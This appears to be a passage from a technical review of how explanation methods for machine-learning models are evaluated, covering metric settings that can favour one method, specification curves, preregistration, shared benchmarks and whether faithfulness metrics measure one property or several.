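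A model may not have a unique circuit to recover. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions, in which many different circuits reproduced the output without error and the number of valid explanations grew quickly with network size. Good recovery in a compiled model shows that an algorithm can find a circuit when exactly one exists for a given ablation. It gives little reason to expect that a circuit found in a large language model is the only one, or that another search would return it. Researchers studying a large model also have no known program to consult when they must decide, as with the position connection, whether information common to every prompt belongs to the task.

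Tests with known answers can still reveal that a procedure cannot find real differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed such a test because their main result was that circuits for rare and common words do not compute different things. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one that required copying a token from the prompt and one that required ignoring the prompt and recalling a memorized answer. Direct ablations showed that the two rules relied on different groups of components in six of the trained models, and the circuit search then found the difference in all six. The researchers designed the rules to differ sharply, so this is weaker evidence that the search would find a subtler difference in a larger model.

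## Choosing the metric as a way to get a favorable result

If the replacement value or the number of features removed can change which explanation scores best, whoever chooses those settings has some control over the result. Psychologists described the same problem in their own field in 2011, and their account closely fits explanation research.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

By convention, psychologists call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. When an effect doesn't exist, about 5% of experiments should therefore find it anyway. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, pointed out that this rate holds only if the researcher plans one analysis and sticks to it. But researchers often decide as they go along whether to collect more data, which participants to exclude and which measures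 to combine. Simmons and colleagues called these decisions "researcher degrees of freedom".

They estimated the resulting false-positive rate by simulating experiments in which no effect existed. The simulated researcher tries several ordinary analyses, and the experiment counts as a false positive if any of them gives a significant result.

| What the researcher can decide after seeing the data | False positives |
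|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add ten participants to each group | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

They also ran a real experiment and used such choices to get statistically significant evidence that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger.

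Simmons and colleagues argued that researchers, without being dishonest, tend to settle on the defensible option that suits them. In about 30 articles they checked, the cutoff for a response that was "too fast" to count ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, among other rules, and none of these cutoffs is necessarily wrong. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies the argument to tests of AI systems. It cites the statisticians Gelman and Loken for the point that having many defensible analyses causes trouble even when nobody consciously looks for a good result.

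In explanation research, ranking first in a comparison plays the role that statistical significance plays in psychology, but replication offers less protection. When psychologists repeat an experiment with new participants, a chance result usually disappears. But if a replacement value happens to favor one explanation method, it will probably favor that method again on new images. Nobody can show afterwards that the value was wrong, because nobody has the correct explanations.

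Authors also tend to score their own methods. Petsiuk and colleagues, for example, introduced the deletion and insertion metrics in the same paper as the explanation method that scored best on both. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* describes a milder form of the problem, in which authors put most of their effort into the new method and may not get the best out of its competitors.

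The best evidence on the size of this bias comes from another field. In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) collected comparisons of methods for cleaning up data from one kind of genetic test. In papers that introduced a method, it beat the older competitor in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). When researchers who had developed neither method compared the same pairs, the newer one won 64.3% of the time. The person extracting the results knew which papers had introduced a method, and ordinary confidence intervals couldn't be used because the comparisons weren't independent. The gap is still large, though the 64.3% win rate suggests that the newer methods were somewhat better on average.

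### What published papers do

The table shows how researchers evaluated their results in the seven studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed.

| Subject of the study | Units | Replaced as | Values written in | Token positions | What the researchers overwrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | heads, neurons | nodes | normal prompt | all | the circuit |
| Factual recall | layers | nodes | normal prompt | specific | the circuit |
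| "Mary" and "John" | heads | nodes | mean | specific | everything else |
| Automated discovery | heads, MLPs | edges | corrupted prompt | all | everything else |
| Docstring | heads | nodes | normal prompt | all | the circuit |
| Later year | heads, MLPs | paths | corrupted prompt | all | everything else |
| Sports players | heads, MLPs | paths | corrupted prompt | specific | everything else |

In two of the seven studies, the "Mary" and "John" study and the Docstring study, the researchers also found the circuit with one procedure and evaluated it with another. The variety across the studies gives later researchers a published precedent for many combinations of settings, and scores from different rows are hard to compare. The variety alone is not evidence that anyone chose settings to get a favorable result, because the studies had different models and aims.

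Edin and colleagues criticized eleven studies for comparing AOPC across models. These studies shared an unsound convention, which is the opposite problem from each choosing a metric to suit its result. Eight of them proposed new architectures or training strategies for learning explanations, so a better score for the new model supported the paper's main claim. Some of those improvements may be artifacts, because a model that relies on fewer features can score better with equally accurate explanations. The standard metric could therefore favor the new model even if no one chose it for that reason.

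Surveys of the literature describe limited testing of explanation methods. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the data sets and models used in 15 earlier papers. Eight of those papers introduced well-known attribution methods, and no two of the eight used the same combination of data sets and models. Only three of the 15 addressed whether rankings were consistent. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compares 18 evaluation studies and finds that researchers typically used one or two metrics for each property they assessed. Grad-CAM did well in some of those studies and badly in others.

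*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of more than 300 papers, found that 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few attractive examples, and 58% included a quantitative test. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model's answers indicated that 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 17% proposed a new metric. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a sample of only 25. The researchers also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom 26.5% named unclear parameter choices as a difficulty.

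Nobody seems to have counted how often authors justify a replacement value, or try a second one and report both. The closest evidence is in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, where Gipiškis and Kurasova review eleven surveys published between 2021 and 2025. They conclude that few researchers who propose a metric test how sensitive it is to its settings, and that authors rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between metrics.

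### An attempt to make each method win

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, tested how far a researcher could push a comparison without leaving the range of accepted settings. They compared LRP, Saliency and KernelSHAP by the area under a deletion curve, where lower is better, and removed pixels until the whole image was gone. They varied three settings:

- the number of pixels removed per step (14, 28 or 56, and 112, 224 or 448 for ImageNet)
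- the replacement (Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a blur)
- whether to normalize the attribution scores first

These common choices in published research give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, changing only the replacement changed which method scored best.

| Method | Uniform noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | **19.31** |
| Saliency | **20.23** | 22.96 |
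| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

For each method, Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched the 18 combinations for one that favored it over the other two. They used MNIST, FashionMNIST (items of clothing), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) and ImageNet. The table shows which method had the best score in each case. The starting settings are the ones they chose as typical of the literature.

| Data set | Images | Starting settings | Search favoring LRP | Search favoring Saliency | Search favoring KernelSHAP |
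|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | Saliency | LRP | Saliency | Saliency |
| FashionMNIST | 1,000 | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 500 | LRP | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
| ImageNet | 100 | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency | Saliency |

On PneumoniaMNIST, any of the three methods could win. On FashionMNIST and ImageNet, Saliency won regardless of which method the search was meant to favor. Excluding the four cases in which the favored method was already ahead, the search succeeded in three of the remaining eight.

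Some of the results are also close. KernelSHAP won on PneumoniaMNIST with 19.55 against Saliency's 19.95, and Saliency's win there was 19.61 against 19.99. On ImageNet, the search for KernelSHAP narrowed the three scores to 74.21, 74.66 and 74.93, which a researcher could report as a tie. That comparison used only 100 images, and the scores have no confidence intervals. The MNIST reversal is more convincing because its gaps are several points wide.

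The search may have understated how much choosing the metric can favor a method, because it optimized for a low score for the favored method and high scores for its rivals, not for first place. In the FashionMNIST search for KernelSHAP, for example, KernelSHAP scored 37.36, far ahead of LRP at 43.80 but behind Saliency at 31.83.

Wickstrøm and colleagues also improved each method's score separately. On MNIST, LRP went from 25.20 to 7.86. Much of that improvement probably comes from taking fewer steps. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so removing 28 at a time takes 28 steps and removing 56 takes 14. The score appears to be a sum over the steps rather than an average, so halving the number of steps would roughly halve the score without any change in the explanation.

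The value that replaces deleted pixels can favor a particular method even in a linear model, as Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show in *Back to the Baseline*. Suppose one pixel has weight 3 and value 0.1, and another has weight 1 and value 0.9. Setting them to zero changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Gradient × input, which ranks pixels by weight times value, is optimal for deletion with zeros, while saliency, which ranks them by weight, is optimal with the added noise. Saliency's lead on MNIST with uniform noise fits this pattern, though a trained network isn't linear. Picard and colleagues also tested more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images and concluded that a researcher could manipulate the deletion ranking by choosing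 the replacement value.

### How likely a favorable setting is

Suppose three methods are equally good, so that each has a one-in-three chance of scoring best with any given combination of settings. If the 18 combinations were independent, the chance that at least one of them favored a given method would be

$$1-\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^{18}\approx 99.9\%.$$

Under these assumptions, an author who tried all 18 and reported one could nearly always report a win.

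The combinations are not independent, though. Standardizing the attribution scores, or dividing them by the largest, leaves the pixels in the same order, and a deletion curve depends only on that order. Unless the normalization does something else, such as discarding minus signs, half of the 18 combinations repeat the other half. Changing the number of pixels per step from 28 to 56 also repeats nearly the same test. With fewer independent combinations, the chance of a favorable result is lower.

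| Independent combinations | Chance that at least one favors a given method |
|---|---|
| 18 | 99.9% |
| 9 | 97.4% |
| 3 | 70.4% |
| 1 | 33.3% |

Settings are more strongly correlated for some metrics than for others. Stassin and colleagues compared rankings of explanation methods under different replacement values. For selectivity, a relative of deletion, Kendall's tau between the rankings stayed above 0.85, so an author would gain little by trying another replacement value. For some other faithfulness metrics, tau fell below 0.2. Picard and colleagues found that insertion rankings were much steadier than deletion rankings across 11 replacement values. They do not count this in insertion's favor, because most of the insertion score comes from heavily altered images, which are out of distribution.

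In Wickstrøm and colleagues' experiment, the favored method came first in 7 of 12 searches (58%), including those where it was already ahead. With three equally good methods and 18 independent combinations, a given method would come first at least once 99.9% of the time. The lower observed rate could be due to correlated settings, real differences between the methods, or the indirect goal of the search. With ten equally good methods, the expected rate would fall to 85%.

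### Whether researchers have done this on purpose

Picard and colleagues' proof and the PneumoniaMNIST results are good evidence that a researcher can select favorable settings, at least when the methods are close. The seven circuit studies and Duan and colleagues' list show that settings also differ between published papers. But it doesn't follow that any author tried several settings and kept the one that helped, and none of the studies above documents such a case.

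Direct evidence of this practice would be hard to get, because papers rarely record which settings researchers tried and dropped. Simmons and colleagues cited a survey in which about 70% of behavioral scientists admitted to looking at their results before deciding when to stop collecting data, but no comparable survey of explanation researchers seems to exist.

Auditors can't reliably detect selection from the scores either, according to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output, such as a higher income on a rejected loan application. In the paper's experiments, quality scores often varied more between random seeds than between honest and cherry-picked explanations. Cherry-picked explanations frequently scored near the middle of the normal range,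 and cherry-picking could even improve the scores. The experiments covered the choice of explanations rather than metric settings, but the difficulty is similar, because a deletion score computed with blur is the same whether the author chose blur in advance or after trying noise.

Buchka and colleagues' results suggest that it may matter little to readers whether selection is deliberate or accidental. An author who investigates a disappointing score for the new method, but accepts one for a competitor without checking it, will produce a biased comparison even without intending to deceive.

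### Ranking over all the settings

Wickstrøm and colleagues' own remedy is to stop choosing one combination and average over all of them. For each combination, they rank the methods from 0 (the lowest score) upward and divide by the number of methods. The Mean Resilience Rank is the average of these values over the set $A$ of accepted combinations:

$$\mathbf{r}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\frac{R(a)}{M},$$

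where $R(a)$ lists the ranks under combination $a$ and $M$ is the number of methods. With three methods, the possible values run from 0 to 0.67, and lower is better here.

| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | PneumoniaMNIST | ImageNet | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.14 |
| Saliency | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.41 ± 0.30 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |

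Saliency won three of the four comparisons with the starting settings but has the worst average rank, which is a strong argument against relying on one combination. LRP and KernelSHAP differ by only 0.02, far less than the spreads, so the table shows no clear winner.

The average ranks also suggest that the search missed some wins. LRP could average 0.26 on ImageNet only if it came first in at least four of the 18 combinations, because second place counts 0.33. By the same arithmetic, KernelSHAP came first in at least six on FashionMNIST. Selecting for first place would then have succeeded in nine of the 12 cases instead of seven. These inferences need some caution because the table contains errors. The three ranks for a data set should add up to 1, but those for PneumoniaMNIST add up to 0.91.

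Averaging makes it harder to benefit from one lucky combination, but researchers still choose which combinations to include, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. With only the two MNIST columns above, noise and blur, the average ranks are 0.17 for Saliency, 0.33 for LRP and 0.50 for KernelSHAP, so Saliency wins. If we add two more strengths of blur, each a reasonable choice, and assume that they rank the methods as the original blur did, LRP improves to 0.17, Saliency worsens to 0.25, and LRP wins.

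Ranks don't show the size of the differences between methods, and a method's rank depends on which other methods are compared. Each added method or setting requires more computation.

### Reporting every specification

Averaging still produces one number. A researcher could instead run every reasonable combination of choices and report the full range of results. Simmons and colleagues developed a version of this for psychology called the specification curve, which plots the result under each combination.

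*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied the idea to circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. Mahale varied the search method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the output metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random seed, using only options found in published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers matter and how many components are involved. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different claims 73.2% of the time.

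The most common claim, with 41.1% of the combinations, was that many components concentrated in the early layers carry out the task. The second most common, with 28.5%, was that a few components in the late layers do. An author could publish either claim with a defensible method section. Publishing the whole distribution would show readers that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

Much of the variation Mahale reports comes from circuit size, because large circuits touch nearly every component. Among circuits of equal size, and with claims only about layers, the rate of disagreement was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The surviving combinations also overrepresent comprehensiveness, since nearly all those that used it produced a circuit, while 78% of those that used sufficiency did not. The study covers one small model and one task.

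### Fixing the choices in advance

Preregistration means publishing the analysis plan before seeing the results. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) came to prefer it after seeing how authors used their earlier proposal, which only asked them to disclose what they had done. Of 23 articles that cited the disclosure rules, only four cited all of them. The rule cited most often was the least important, a minimum of 20 participants per group.

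Preregistration suits explanation research less well than psychology, where a researcher can register a plan before collecting any data. The photographs and trained networks used to compare explanation methods are usually already public, so an author can quickly compute a deletion score and then register the metric. Simmons and colleagues recognize this limit for anyone who analyzes existing data, and in such cases they recommend full disclosure and checks with many alternative specifications.

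Even an honest preregistered plan fixes only the choices it specifies. When Mahale fixed the output metric, the most influential single choice, two combinations of the other choices still led to different claims 59.4% of the time. Fixing any other single choice left the rate above 70%. Two careful researchers who registered different plans could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either doing anything wrong.

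Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a lighter form of disclosure, a standard card to accompany each new metric. It lists the metric's assumptions, its known disagreements with other metrics and its "gaming risk", meaning how a method could score well without being more faithful. The card alerts authors and reviewers to the problem but doesn't restrict which metrics authors use. Few authors will volunteer a weakness unless conferences ask for it, and the proposal suggests making the card part of peer review.

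### Shared benchmarks and the choice of settings

A shared benchmark takes the choice of metrics away from whoever proposes a new method. Klein and colleagues built one with 17 explanation methods, 20 metrics and three kinds of input (images, 3D scans and point clouds). It covers 7,560 combinations. Expected Gradients did best overall, and none of the 18 earlier studies they compared had included it. They report each method's average rank and the spread across metrics, so a reader can tell a method that most metrics favor from one that a few favor strongly.

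The metrics mostly agreed about KernelSHAP, Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP, but for occlusion, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and a relative of Grad-CAM, they agreed better than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. Authors who want a favorable metric therefore have more to choose from if their method is in the second group.

Duan and colleagues pool rankings over 13 trained networks, each tested in MoRF and LeRF order. They count how often one method beats another across these 26 cases and convert the win rates into scores on a single scale. Pooling reduces the effect of any one lucky case but, like the symmetric relevance gain, it can hide disagreement between the two removal orders.

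Benchmark designers also make choices that can affect the results. Klein and colleagues fixed the settings of each metric for each data set, and Duan and colleagues left out vision transformers. Mahale could test only the ablations that one software library offers, which do not include optimal ablation. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, examined the effect of such choices in a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting patients' survival. They varied the selection of data sets, the performance measure, the treatment of missing results and the way of combining data sets. Depending on these choices, nearly every method could rank near the top or the bottom.

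Someone must still choose the settings, but it matters who does it and when. Benchmark designers who fix the settings before a new method exists can't tune them in its favor, though its developers can still tune the method to the benchmark. Designers can also give reasons for excluding settings. Wickstrøm and colleagues, for example, note that zeros are a poor replacement value for images with a black background, because replacing black pixels with black may change nothing. Miller and colleagues' rule that a test should match the claim narrows the options further. Such arguments can rule out bad settings, but on MNIST they would leave both noise and blur, which rank different methods first.

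## Whether the metrics measure one thing badly or several things

Researchers need some view of why the metrics disagree before they can choose settings on principle. One view is that faithfulness is a single property that the metrics measure noisily, so researchers should test the metrics and keep the best. Another is that each metric measures a different property of an explanation, so no metric is best in general. Some researchers conclude that people shouldn't base decisions on the current metrics at all.

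### Noisy instruments for one property

Some of the disagreement between faithfulness metrics looks like noise in measuring a single property. Sensitivity-*n*, for example, gave the same attributions different scores depending on which random pixels it removed. If noise is the whole problem, researchers can solve it by testing the metrics on pairs of explanations in which one is clearly better.

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, did this for six metrics that score explanations of text classifiers. They had noticed a conflict over the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation last of four, while a metric based on how many words have to go before the predicted label changes ranked it first. To decide which metric to trust, they estimated each metric's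 *diagnosticity*, the probability that the metric $F$ gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v).$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that $F$ scores it as more faithful.

They didn't know which explanations were more faithful, so they built pairs in which one was very likely better. One explanation came from an established method such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, and the other gave every word a random score. They proved that if, for example, the random explanation is better less than 5% of the time, the estimate is off by less than 5 points. The table shows averages over three data sets, with 8,000 pairs for each combination of data set and classifier.

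| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, small convolutional network | Model runs per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity (does confidence rise as more important words are added?) | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation of importance with the effect of removing each word | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
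| Does removing the top word change the label? | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which scored highest and needed few model runs. The low score in the bottom row is weaker evidence against that metric than it looks. Removing one word rarely changes the label, so the metric usually gives both explanations the same score, and the test counts a tie as a failure.

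Two metrics can both get high grades and still disagree. If comprehensiveness is wrong on 23.3% of the pairs and sufficiency on 26.4%, they could contradict each other on as many as 49.7%, which would happen if they were never wrong on the same pair. The test also compares established methods only with random scores, but researchers usually want to compare established methods with one another. Two of the methods, LIME and word omission, work by removing words, which probably helps them on metrics that also remove words.

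The grades don't transfer well to close variants either. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) applied the same kind of test to normalized versions of the two metrics, on partly different data sets. Comprehensiveness averaged 0.394 and sufficiency 0.349, both below the 0.5 expected by chance. The "soft" versions, which remove words probabilistically, reached 0.529 and 0.462. The metrics still ranked the explanation methods differently.

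Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, avoid the need for a pair with a known winner. Like Tomsett and colleagues, they test whether a metric behaves consistently. Their framework, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the image or to the network's weights and makes two demands:

- If the noise is too small to change the prediction, the scores and the ranking of explanation methods should hardly change.
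- If the noise is large enough to change the prediction, the scores should change a lot and get worse.

They check each demand on both the scores and the rankings, then average the four results into a score where 1 is perfect. On ImageNet, Pixel-Flipping, a close relative of deletion, scored 0.698 and faithfulness correlation scored 0.480. The gap was widest for rankings under small noise, where about 71% of the explanation methods kept their places with Pixel-Flipping, compared with about 34% with faithfulness correlation. That experiment used three explanation methods, and randomly reshuffling three items leaves one of them, or 33%, in place on average. Faithfulness correlation therefore ranked the methods about as consistently as chance would, which is a measurement failure whatever the metric is supposed to measure.

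But passing such a test proves little. A metric called complexity, which measures only how spread out the importance scores are, without querying the model, kept its ranking perfectly stable under small noise. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may not be valid.

### Planting the right answer

A stricter test needs an explanation that is faithful by construction. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built such explanations for language models by editing facts in the models. In one task, they edited one copy of a model to falsely treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to falsely treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer that she is not a singer, but for different reasons. An explanation that calls her a researcher is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. A metric passes if it gives the matching explanation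 a higher score, so random scoring would pass half the time.

In the main experiments, the researchers inserted the false facts through the prompt and wrote the explanations themselves. The table shows how often each of five metrics passed on this fact-checking task for two models.

| What the metric does | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the explanation with ellipses | 0.824 | 0.280 |
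| Cuts the explanation short | 0.752 | 0.416 |
| Inserts mistakes into the explanation | 0.493 | 0.405 |
| Paraphrases the explanation | 0.561 | 0.563 |
| Compares the words that drove the answer with those that drove the explanation | 0.559 | 0.598 |

Under the first three metrics, a change in the model's prediction counts as a sign that the explanation was faithful, while under paraphrasing it counts as a sign that the explanation was unfaithful. The metric that scored best on Qwen scored worst on Gemma, where it fell below chance. Paraphrasing was the only metric that scored above 0.50 on all four tasks with both models, and its lead over chance was statistically significant in just five of those eight cases.

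Some of these failures have a simple fix, which supports the view that the problem is poor measurement. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, the metric that cuts explanations short passed 3% of the time when it recorded only whether the prediction changed, and 75% of the time when it recorded how far the prediction moved. Ties explain much of the difference, as they did for Chan and colleagues.

The planted answer isn't always reliable, however. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the edited model rated the matching explanation as more likely text than the other one. It nearly always did on the fact-checking task, but it did so less than half the time on a task about analogies between cities and countries, probably because the planted facts contradicted famous ones. On the analogies, the metric that compares the driving words scored 0.939 for Gemma and 0.318 for Qwen. Because the planted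 facts are in doubt, these scores can't show whether the metric or the answer key was wrong.

### The case against using the metrics at all

Chan and colleagues had suggested testing the metrics on a model simple enough that the correct explanation can be read from it. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, did so with decision trees, which compute an output through a series of yes-or-no checks on single features. They trained one tree on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. The explanation of each output listed the pixels the tree had checked, weighted by how useful each check had been for sorting the training data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues consider these explanations perfect, so they expected the metrics to give them perfect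 scores.

| Metric | Perfect score, as they define it | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | tens of millions |

They conclude that the metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" and that researchers need new ones, especially for medical tasks with few classes. They say all four metrics got worse on textured backgrounds, but AOPC improved very slightly.

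They also give a reason for pessimism that doesn't depend on these numbers. Many classifiers have a catch-all class, such as "no disease", for any input that fits nowhere else. Blanking part of a healthy scan leaves it in the same class, so the classifier's confidence hardly changes, whichever part the explanation highlights. Comprehensiveness would then be close to 0 for every explanation of a healthy scan. This seriously limits removal metrics, but only for the catch-all class. Explanations of a positive diagnosis can still score well or badly.

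A second pessimistic result concerns graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules as networks of connected points. Shanklin and colleagues cite Azzolin and colleagues (2025) for the conclusion that faithfulness may not be "a sensible design goal", at least in that setting. Azzolin and colleagues also recommend choosing a metric's parameters to suit the task, which implies that a suitable metric can still be useful.

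The experiment with decision trees is weaker evidence than it appears, because the expected scores are questionable. The trees learned to predict a number between about −0.92 and 0.92. If the output for an image is 0, it can fall by at most about 0.92, so no explanation could get an AOPC of 1. Edin and colleagues made the same point with linear models, whose correct attributions scored 0.75 and 0.90. Infidelity can reach 0 only if the importance scores predict changes in the output, but the weights in these explanations measure something else.

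Suppose a small decision tree checks whether pixel A is bright (yes), then whether pixel B is bright (no), and outputs 0.8. An explanation that lists A and B correctly describes what the tree checked. But B is already black, so a metric that removes pixels by turning them black measures no effect from removing B and gives the explanation a lower score. The explanation fully identifies the pixels the tree checked but is a poor guide to which pixels would change the output.

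The fall in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is harder to dismiss, because the same procedure produced the explanations both times. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the fall to out-of-distribution inputs, since black patches are normal on a black background but unusual on a textured one. That is plausible, but the two scores also come from different trees, which could account for some of the difference.

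Tests of faithfulness metrics also disagree with one another, so choosing a metric by testing requires choosing a test. In MetaQuantus, Pixel-Flipping beat faithfulness correlation. In the decision-tree test, faithfulness correlation came closest to its expected score on black backgrounds, while AOPC, which removes pixels in ranked order as Pixel-Flipping does, was far from its own.

### Different questions

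Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of how metrics can ask different questions. They write every metric in one form:

$$\text{Faith}_\Sigma(e;x,s)=\underset{\omega\sim\nu}{\mathcal{A}}\left[\ell(\omega;s)\right],$$

where $e$ is the explanation, $x$ the input and $s$ the model's score for the output being explained. Computing it takes three steps.

1. Draw comparison inputs from $\nu$. These are altered copies of $x$.
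2. Use the rule $\ell$ to rate how well the model's response to each one fits the claim that the explanation supposedly makes.
3. Combine the ratings with $\mathcal{A}$, which is usually an average.

They call a particular choice of all three a faithfulness specification. They rewrote eight published metrics as specifications without changing how any metric ranks explanations. Six of the eight are enough to show the pattern.

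| Metric | Claim that it tests | Comparison inputs | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | The scores predict how far the output moves | Perturbed copies of the input | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Higher total scores go with larger drops | Random subsets replaced | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The output depends on these features | The input without them | Single comparison |
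| Prediction gap on important features | Disturbing these features moves the output | Noise added to the top features | Average |
| Sufficiency | These features are enough | Only these features | Single comparison |
| Insertion | The top-ranked features restore the output quickly | Features added back in order | Average |

Small differences in the claim a metric tests can reverse a ranking. Comprehensiveness rewards only a drop in the output, while the prediction gap rewards a change in either direction. Suppose that disturbing feature A lowers the output by 0.1, and disturbing feature B raises it by 0.3 because B was evidence against the prediction. If both metrics are applied to the same altered inputs, comprehensiveness ranks A higher and the prediction gap ranks B higher, and each ranking is correct for the claim its metric tests.

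Using ideas from the theory of measurement in social science, Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three possible sources of disagreement between metrics:

- Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as people do about fairness. One might require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation, and another might require only that removing the explanation lowers the score.
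- Researchers may share one general idea that leaves the details open, and fill in the details differently.
- Researchers may agree on exactly what to measure and use different instruments, each with its own errors.

They argue that the metrics differ mainly because researchers fill in the details differently. One argument is that all eight metrics are calculated from the same evidence, the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, so their designers don't have rival ideas of faithfulness. Each rewritten metric also reproduces the original's rankings exactly, so the metrics differ because they define different quantities, not because of measurement errors.

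This argument is not decisive. The common form admits only metrics that use the model's scores on those inputs, so the shared evidence is partly a result of which metrics the form includes. Metrics with different definitions could also share a target. For example, shoe size and arm span are different quantities, but either can be used to estimate a person's height.

Their other argument is stronger. An explanation can be accurate or inaccurate only if it makes a definite claim, and the usual forms of explanation don't. Suppose a model classifies a review as positive, and the rationale lists only "not", from the phrase "not bad". The rationale may well be accurate if it means that the prediction depends on "not", but it is almost certainly inaccurate if it means that "not" alone is enough for the prediction. No metric, however precise, can grade the rationale until someone decides which it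 means.

Experiments described earlier also suggest that the metrics measure several things. Shanklin and colleagues got reversals from a four-feature model with no noise. When Hase and colleagues trained models on masked text, the gaps between replacement methods almost vanished, but comprehensiveness and sufficiency still disagreed about which search method was better. Better measurement can remove disagreements caused by error, but it would not remove those that arise because the metrics measure different things.

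Miller and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about circuits, which the common form doesn't cover. They argue that "the ablation partly determines the task" because zero and mean ablation require a circuit to do different things, and they ask researchers to state exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform. In both accounts, a score means little until researchers specify the claim they are testing, but Miller and colleagues also rule out some tests as simply wrong.

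### A rejected loan application

If the right metric depends on the use, a real use should narrow the choice. Shanklin and colleagues try this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. In 2022 researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which reasons to list, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure starts from a reference profile that the lender would approve and switches it to the applicant's values one factor at a time. It averages each factor's effect on the risk score over every possible order of switching, a form of Shapley value, and lists the factors with the largest averages. For notices of a fixed length, Shanklin and colleagues prove that this always picks the notice with the best score on a version of faithfulness correlation, so the procedure commits the bank to a faithfulness metric.

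In their example, an applicant has four problems. A short credit history and high utilization (use of most of the available credit) together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. A past delinquency adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley calculation splits the joint effect, giving 2 each to history and utilization, so a notice with room for two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either delinquency or inquiries.

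The same numbers give scores for other notices and other metrics. Here "removing" a factor means setting it to the reference value.

| Notice names | Average Shapley value | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Average gain from correcting one named factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | **2.75** | 5.5 | **4** | 2.75 |
| Delinquency, utilization | 2.5 | **7** | 6.5 | 3.5 |
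| History, utilization | 2 | 4 | 5.5 | **4** |

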